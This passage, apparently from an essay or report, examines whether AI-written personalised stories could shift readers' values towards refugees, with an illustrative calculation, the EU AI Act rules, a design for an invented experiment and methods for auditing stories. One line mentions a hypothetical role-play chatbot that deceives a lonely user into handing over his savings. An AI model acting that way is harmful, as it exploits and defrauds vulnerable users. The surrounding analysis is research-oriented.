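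Readers who request their own stories can exclude any view they disagree with. In Gupta and colleagues' data, people with at least two fiction conversations repeated or nearly repeated a request 42 percent of the time on average, and the ten heaviest users did so 85 percent of the time. Some were probably dissatisfied with the first version, while others seem to have enjoyed the variations. Gupta and colleagues worry about readers who direct and consume fiction without ever encountering another person's point of view.

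If someone always asks for stories in which her side is right, the stories are unlikely to change her mind, but they may make her more certain and leave her less time for other people's stories. Repetition is not new, however. Gupta and colleagues mention an audiobook listener who played Stieg Larsson's crime trilogy repeatedly, for more than five hours a day.

These readers still leave some choices to the model. One user dictated the plot of a time-travel romance, down to the purchase of a scarf, but left all the dialogue to ChatGPT. The model uses its defaults for whatever a user doesn't specify, so even a story made to order can contain values the reader never requested.

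### A rough calculation

Suppose a charity persuades one in ten adults in a country of 50 million to read Samira's story. It improves their attitudes to refugees by 0.2 standard deviations, and half of that effect lasts. These numbers are invented, though 0.2 is close to what experiments find for a typical story. Averaged over the whole population, the lasting change is

$$0.10 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.01$$

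standard deviations, or a quarter of a point on the 100-point rating of refugees. Now suppose the country is evenly split on whether to admit more refugees, and that attitudes follow a bell curve with the dividing line in the middle. The curve's height there is about 0.4, so a shift of 0.01 standard deviations moves about 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 of the population across the line. Support rises from 50 to 50.4 percent, or by about 200,000 people. This would decide only a very close referendum.

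The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Scenario | Average change (SD) | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of adults read one story | 0.01 | 0.4 points |
| The same people read many such stories | 0.02 | 0.8 points |
| 100,000 people read 50 stories each | 0.0004 | 0.02 points |
| 10% read the story and another 8% read an opposing one | 0.002 | 0.08 points |

The second and third rows assume that each new story has half the effect of the one before, so a long series has at most twice the effect of the first story. If every story had the same effect, ten stories would raise support by more than 3 points. That seems optimistic, given that a year of *New Dawn* did not move most of its listeners' beliefs in the intended direction.

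The third row has the same 5 million readings as the first, but concentrates them among heavy users. Each heavy user changes twice as much as a casual reader, yet the country as a whole hardly changes. Total use is therefore a poor measure of influence on the population, though that influence might matter a great deal for the heavy users themselves. In the last row, where each story reaches only people who already lean its way, the two groups move further apart, but their changes nearly cancel in the average.

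### Reasons for concern and for doubt

The main reason for concern is that a few models can write stories for hundreds of millions of people. Human novelists have different prejudices, which partly cancel out. If a model tilts every story slightly in the same direction, its other stories don't offset the tilt, and the 10 percent in the calculation could become most of the population. This argument assumes that default plots change readers, which is untested. As Rettberg and Wigers point out, Hallmark films told much the same story long before AI, yet people still move to cities.

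People's limited attention is a good reason to doubt that AI stories will influence values at scale. AI makes stories easy to write, but a charity still has to get people to read them, and AI propaganda has mostly failed to attract an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that some AI posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. But the Iranian cartoons did find an audience, and a company that offers stories inside a popular chatbot already has one.

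Self-selection should also limit persuasion, because people who dislike refugees are unlikely to request Samira's story. It protects readers less from values that a story takes for granted, because someone who asks for a romance has not chosen its assumptions about money, family or foreigners, and may not notice them.

AI stories also have to compete with human novels, films and conversations, many of which promote opposing values. The two influences are equally strong only if both sides have similar resources and reach the same people. Distrust of AI may limit the influence of AI stories, because an AI label can make a story less absorbing. But readers often can't identify an unlabelled AI story, and people who request stories from a chatbot already know that an AI is writing them.

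A single AI story campaign seems unlikely to change a country's values much. It is harder to rule out a large effect from people reading stories with the same slant every day for years, mainly because there is so little evidence about it.

### Using AI stories to reduce prejudice

The same tools could do some good. *New Dawn* and *Little Mosque on the Prairie* needed writers, actors and broadcasters. A model could draft similar stories for languages and communities too small to attract a producer, and local people could correct them. No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI-written stories reduce prejudice against a group. The closest evidence comes from the American school district where AI-composed stories based on residents' experiences increased trust in and respect for people with other views.

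Some research outside fiction is also encouraging. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss research in which talking with a chatbot about the evidence durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

The plots a model writes by default would be an obstacle. A story in which a festival reconciles two communities might insult people who have lived through a massacre. Someone who knows the conflict would have to decide the plot, which is probably the hardest part of the work and the part where a model saves the least effort.

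### When influence becomes manipulation

Almost every novelist tries to move readers, so trying to influence someone through a story can't be enough to count as manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making without their awareness. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the manipulator's own standards, for example by making a person afraid of something the manipulator knows is harmless.

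If a charity publishes Samira's story under its own name as fiction, and sincerely thinks she deserves sympathy, it isn't manipulating readers on either view. If it invents an author who claims to have lived through these events, it probably is on both. The views differ on an app that tracks how each scene affects a reader's attitude to refugees and secretly picks the next scene to make that attitude more favorable. This is manipulation on the hidden-influence view even if every fact is accurate, but it may not be on Noggle's view if the app's makers believe the resulting attitude is right.

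The hidden-influence view seems better here, although it risks condemning ordinary novels, whose readers also forget that someone is trying to influence them. But novel readers know an author chose the scenes, and they can compare notes with others who read the same text. The app's reader doesn't know that the story is adjusting to her, and she can't compare notes because nobody else has read her version.

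Neither view covers default plots, because nobody intends their influence. They could still change people's values more than a deliberate campaign does, so their influence could be a problem even if it isn't manipulation.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act uses a narrower definition of manipulation than either philosophical view. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Distorting people's decisions doesn't have to be the system's objective, as long as it is the effect. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or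 a person's social or economic situation.

Article 5 has no exemption for fiction, but most fiction doesn't meet its conditions. For example, feeling slightly warmer towards refugees after reading a story is not a harmful decision. Article 5 would much more clearly cover a role-play character that deceives a lonely user into handing over his savings.

Since August 2026, Article 50's transparency rules have required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Creative work is not exempt, but readers won't normally see the mark, and a mark in text may not survive rewriting.

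The duties to tell people directly that content is AI-generated are more limited. A business or public body that uses AI to make a deepfake (realistic images, audio or video that people could mistake for the real thing) must disclose that it is AI-generated. If the deepfake is part of a clearly artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the disclosure can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A video of a Lego-style president would probably not count as a deepfake, since nobody would mistake it for real footage.

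An organisation must visibly disclose that a text is AI-written only when it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even this disclosure isn't required if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A publisher could therefore normally sell an AI-written novel about Samira without mentioning AI on the cover. A chatbot that played Samira would have to tell users they were talking to an AI, unless this was obvious.

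## How to measure the influence of AI stories

No published experiment seems to have tested whether weeks of reading AI stories change anyone's values. The closest evidence on how to test this comes from longer chatbot trials. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some got a version that tried to befriend them, and others got a cold, formal one. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Personalised stories might lose their appeal in the same way, or their influence might build up, and a single session can't show which.

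The invented study below tests whether a month of personalised AI stories makes readers more morally concerned about refugees.

### Six groups of readers

Participants read three short texts a week on an app for four weeks. Six of the twelve texts come from an AI, and the other six are ordinary stories by human authors. Researchers randomly assign each person to a base group or one of five other groups. Only the AI texts vary between groups, and each of the five differs from the base group in one respect.

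| Group | The six AI texts | What a comparison with the base group shows |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Stories about refugees, fitted to the reader, with a fixed plot and an AI label | – |
| Unrelated | The same kind of stories, but about other subjects | Whether the refugee content has any effect |
| Argument | Articles with the same facts, also fitted to the reader | Whether telling the facts as stories adds anything |
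| Generic | Stories about refugees, fitted to somebody else | Whether a match with the reader's own life adds anything |
| Interactive | Stories in which the reader decides what the main character does | Whether deciding adds anything |
| Unlabelled | The base group's kind of stories, without the AI label | How much the label changes the effect |

The articles have to be personalised too. If the argument group got a standard leaflet, a difference between that group and the base group could come from either the personalisation or the story.

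The generic stories should also be personalised, but to another participant, so that the model follows the same instructions and writes equally detailed stories for both groups. A bus driver in Leeds might read about a heroine whose life resembles that of a dentist in Cardiff. If only one group's stories were personalised, the instructions to personalise could themselves affect the results. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had the person's survey answers, and the control version had no information about them. After the first session, people in the memory group were already less inclined to take the advice than the control group (d = 0.35), although the chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember. The researchers suspect that the instructions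 to personalise had changed how it talked.

Interactive readers may also steer their stories towards different events. Each base reader's story should therefore follow the path an interactive reader chose, as in the experiment by Steinemann and colleagues, but with the base reader's own details.

Kirk and colleagues also gave 1,506 other people a single conversation and surveyed them a month later. Similarly, a seventh group could read one refugee story and then only unrelated ones, which would show whether six refugee stories have more effect than one.

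### What to ask and when

The most direct way to measure moral concern is to have readers judge cases that appear in none of the stories. They might be asked whether a landlord may turn away a family for being refugees, or whether a hospital should treat a man whose asylum claim has failed. In a few cases, a refugee should be in the wrong, for example by cheating a neighbour. These cases help distinguish readers who have become fairer to refugees from those who have become more partial to them and excuse the cheating too.

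Attitude questions should leave room for scores to rise. When Quan and colleagues asked older adults to rate AI health stories, more than half of the answers to every question were 7 out of 7. Researchers can use a pilot survey to find questions on which people disagree more.

To measure perceived norms, researchers could ask participants how many out of ten people in their town would object if someone called refugees scroungers. The story may hardly change these answers, because participants read it alone. To measure costly behaviour, researchers could give each participant a £10 bonus to divide between themselves, a refugee charity and two other charities. Including the other charities lets researchers see whether extra money for refugees comes from the participant's own share or from the other charities' shares.

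Participants who guess the study's purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want. Researchers can present the study as a test of a reading app, and the human-written stories help to hide the study's subject. A different team could send the outcome survey, with the refugee questions scattered among many others, as Wilke and colleagues did with their seemingly unrelated survey in Uganda. Researchers should ask at the end what participants thought the study was about, but they should not exclude those who guessed correctly. More people will guess correctly in the groups that read about refugees, so excluding them would make the groups no longer comparable.

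The first outcome survey should come right after the last story, when the effect is probably largest. A second should follow after four weeks, when a passing mood could no longer explain the result, and a third after six months, to test whether the effect has lasted or grown. Some participants should skip the earlier surveys, so they have no earlier answers to repeat.

### A change in values or a passing mood

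Suppose the base group rates refugees 5 points higher than the unrelated group right after the last story. If it also feels more cheerful and rates neighbours and politicians more warmly, the stories may only have put people in a good mood. An effect that disappears within four weeks would also fit this explanation.

If stories change readers' ratings of refugees for six months, the readers' attitudes have really changed, but the change could still depend on a factual belief they took from the stories, such as that most refugees had skilled jobs. Researchers can test this by giving a random half of each group accurate figures before the last survey. If the figures remove the effect, the stories changed what readers believed about refugees, not how much they thought refugees mattered.

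Researchers would have stronger evidence that values had changed if, six months later, readers judged the new cases differently, gave up more of their own bonus, and showed more concern for groups that never appeared in the stories, such as prisoners. Researchers could also explain the study's purpose and then ask the moral questions again. If readers keep their new judgments after learning that the stories were meant to influence them, those judgments at least don't depend on readers being unaware of that purpose.

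### How many readers

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of finding an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of size d. An effect of 0.2 is plausible for the refugee stories compared with unrelated ones, and the formula gives 392 people per group for an effect of that size. Personalisation or a label will probably add less, and an effect of 0.1 requires 1,568 people per group.

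The study has to recruit extra people because some will drop out. Akbulut and colleagues lost about 10 percent of their participants in five days, and Kirk and colleagues lost 11 percent in four weeks. To end with 1,568 people per group if 89 percent finish, the study has to start with about 1,760 per group, or about 10,600 across six groups. If only 70 percent answer after six months, it needs about 13,400 in total. Recruiting more people won't correct the bias if bored or annoyed readers drop out of one group but not another, so researchers should survey everyone they assigned, including those who stopped reading.

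Testing five comparisons also raises the risk of at least one false positive. A simple correction lowers the accepted risk for each comparison from 5 to 1 percent, which raises the number of participants needed by about half. Measuring attitudes beforehand and adjusting for them roughly halves the number needed if the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7.

Interactions take far more participants to detect. Suppose personalisation adds 0.10 standard deviations to the effect of an unlabelled story but only 0.05 to that of a labelled one. Researchers couldn't detect this difference with the six groups, because none of them reads generic stories without a label. Even if they added that group, they would be comparing two differences, as in a test for a sleeper effect. They would need about 12,500 people in each of four groups, or 50,000 in total, to detect the gap of 0.05.

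### Measuring absorption during the story

Because the Transportation Scale relies on memory, researchers have tried several ways of measuring absorption as it happens. In *Characters matter*, Shanahan, Reinhold and colleagues (2019) gave 90 people in three Montana towns a dial to turn as they listened to messages about flood risk. Messages with a hero produced positive feelings, and those with a victim produced slightly negative ones. The researchers took the strength of feeling in either direction as a sign of transportation, but a listener can dislike a message without being absorbed in it. Turning a dial may also interrupt absorption.

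Physiological measures require no effort from the audience, but they can contradict what people report. In *Engagement in video and audio narratives* (Richardson, Griffin and colleagues, 2020), people said they were more involved in video scenes than in audio ones, but their heart rates were higher and their skin responses stronger for audio. The researchers, some of whom worked for the audiobook company Audible, concluded that audio was more engaging physiologically, but audio may just take more effort to follow. *Audience immersion* reports better agreement. Reaction times and the similarity of viewers' heart rhythms partly tracked the immersion they reported, mainly its emotional side.

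Brain imaging is harder still to interpret. For *Functional Brain Connectivity During Narrative Processing Relates to Transportation and Story Influence* (2021), Vaccaro, Scott and colleagues scanned 36 people listening to two podcast stories, one about a neighbour with cancer and one about two boys hitchhiking. Patterns of connected brain activity distinguished more absorbed from less absorbed listeners with over 75 percent accuracy, but only one pattern worked for both stories. Some patterns also predicted willingness to support a cause unrelated to the story, so they may reflect general generosity. Green and Appel warn against inferring a mental process from an active brain region, because each region takes part in many processes.

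Correa, Stone and colleagues (2015) linked such measures to real donations in *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience*. They recorded the brain waves and heartbeats of 49 people watching a storyteller describe an attack on a young cleaner. Afterwards, the viewers could give part of their pay to a related charity, and 17 did, giving $6.74 on average. Twelve of the 26 people who heard a fairer ending donated, compared with 5 of the 23 who heard an unjust one, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Those who gave nothing had a heart-rate pattern that the researchers associate with stress.

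The bodily measures explained 88 percent of the variation in donations, but this figure came from fitting 19 combinations of measurements to 49 people, most of whom had given nothing. Nineteen columns of random numbers would explain about 40 percent on average. The 88 percent is adjusted for the number of combinations, but not for selecting them by how well they fitted these same people. The researchers did not test the formula on anyone new, include a group without a story, or use the Transportation Scale. Two of them held shares in the company that made the headset.

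For a month-long study, a short questionnaire after each story would therefore be the best main measure. Researchers could also record heart rate in a few hundred participants to see whether heart rate predicts later attitudes better than the questionnaire does.

### Measuring influence on ordinary users

People in a paid study read what researchers give them. To learn what happens when they choose for themselves, researchers can use randomised encouragement, in which they offer a random half of a large group a free subscription to a story app. Suppose 30 percent of those with the offer use the app, compared with 10 percent of the others, and concern for refugees ends up 0.02 standard deviations higher among everyone who got the offer. The offer created 20 percentage points of extra use, so the effect on the people it persuaded to read is

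$$\frac{0.02}{0.30 - 0.10} = 0.10$$

standard deviations. This assumes that the offer affects attitudes only by getting people to read. Because most people ignore it, detecting the difference of 0.02 takes about 39,000 people in each half.

A company could withhold a feature, such as the model's memory of the user, from a random few percent of its customers. This would show how the feature affects people who already use the service. But the company's own data cover clicks and reading time, not values, so it would also have to survey users, and many wouldn't answer.

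Researchers without access to a platform can ask its users for their chat histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a project in which people used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT conversations, then donated them and filled in a survey. Repeating the survey every few months would show whether people's values change after they start requesting certain stories. It would not show that the stories caused the change, since someone who is already turning against refugees may start asking for stories that suit her new opinion.

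People who donate their chatbot conversations to researchers are not typical users either. The 237 people who donated their Character.AI conversations for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) were more likely than non-donors to be single, had used the chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but this kind of adjustment depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

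### Consent, privacy and debriefing

Researchers should tell participants beforehand that they may read AI-written stories and that the stories could influence their opinions. They don't have to reveal that the subject is refugees. They also don't have to lie to the unlabelled group, since they can truthfully tell everyone that people wrote some of the stories and an AI wrote others. Anyone who has fled a war should be able to avoid stories about it, so the intake form could list several distressing subjects and let people rule them out.

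A pilot can also reveal problems with the model. Akbulut and colleagues read their pilot conversations, found that the chatbot was making some conversations more emotional, and changed its instructions.

Asking for chat logs can change what people write, so *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did not request them until the final interview. Waiting is fair only if participants can refuse without penalty.

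Removing names from the logs protects people less than they may expect. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the messages contained personal information. After the researchers removed messages in which people described themselves, a freely available model could still usually infer the writer's country and gender, and less reliably their age. It also misclassified half of the women as men, so someone with a leaked log could learn private facts about some people and draw false conclusions about others. As a precaution, a study could analyse the stories on the reader's own device and collect only the results.

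Anonymity also trades off against the right to withdraw. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), donors could not have their histories deleted later because the researchers had kept no link between person and data. Akbulut and colleagues told all participants, including those who had dropped out, which version of the chatbot they had used, and then offered to delete their data. A study with a six-month follow-up must link people to their data anyway to match the surveys, so it can also offer deletion.

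Debriefing should explain the study's purpose and give participants accurate information about refugees. It may not fully undo the stories' influence, since Musolff and colleagues found that people remained influenced by stories they knew were irrelevant. This is a good reason not to run the study with stories that make readers care less about refugees.

### Auditing the stories

An audit examines the stories themselves. Researchers could request 500 stories about a theft in a small town in which one suspect is a refugee, and 500 in which that suspect grew up in the town, with otherwise identical prompts. If the refugee is guilty in 30 percent of the first set and the local man in 20 percent of the second, the difference is much too large to be due to chance. The prompts should include long, detailed requests like those real users write, as well as single lines.

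Besides guilt, coders could record whether the story rewards, blames or invites pity for each character, and whether the character's own actions change the outcome. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of ageism in AI stories, examines who resolves the central conflict and looks for benevolent as well as hostile stereotypes. The same distinction matters in stories about refugees, which can invite pity for a family but leave every decision to a local volunteer.

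At least two people should code some of the stories independently. When Shanahan and colleagues coded heroes and victims in interviews with local residents, agreement was about .88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so people can code roles like these consistently, at least in interviews.

Audits also need human stories for comparison. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), for example, compares characters in AI stories with those in human stories of similar genres and themes. AI stories can be slanted toward a stereotype or against it. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) describes an audit in which ChatGPT gave women too many stereotypically female jobs and too many of some stereotypically male ones, perhaps because developers had tried to correct the bias.

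To find out whether a slant in a model's stories affects readers' moral judgments, researchers would have to give some readers the model's usual stories and others a set with the slant corrected, then compare the two groups' judgments.

### Simulated readers

Using language models in place of human readers would be much cheaper. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested how well this works on 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants (*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, *Nature*, 2026). GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including those published after its training data ended, and were about as accurate as people's combined forecasts. But they consistently overestimated the size of the effects. Hoq and Weninger similarly found that models predicted the direction of several effects correctly, but did not reliably predict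 their size or which people they were largest for (*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, 2026).

Language models standing in for people in an experiment can give realistic answers and still misestimate the experiment's effects. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three models answer as each of 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical methods did, but their estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points out of 100, twice the error of those methods. A typical story changes ratings by about 6 points, so an error of that size would hide its effect. Showing the models example answers from similar people made their answers more realistic but usually made their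 estimates of the effects less accurate.

The errors were largest for behaviour. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was only .11 among real people, but between .39 and .75 among simulated people. A simulated reader who feels sorry for refugees will therefore probably donate too, and a study of values should not assume that feeling leads to action. All three models were small, and newer ones may do better, but neither experiment involved anything close to a month of reading.

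Models can still help researchers choose between drafts of a story or find confusing questions before a study begins. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* also proposes using them within randomised experiments, where a model predicts every participant's answers and researchers survey only some participants to correct the predictions. This could reduce the number of six-month surveys in the refugee study, but only as far as the model's predictions resemble readers' real answers.
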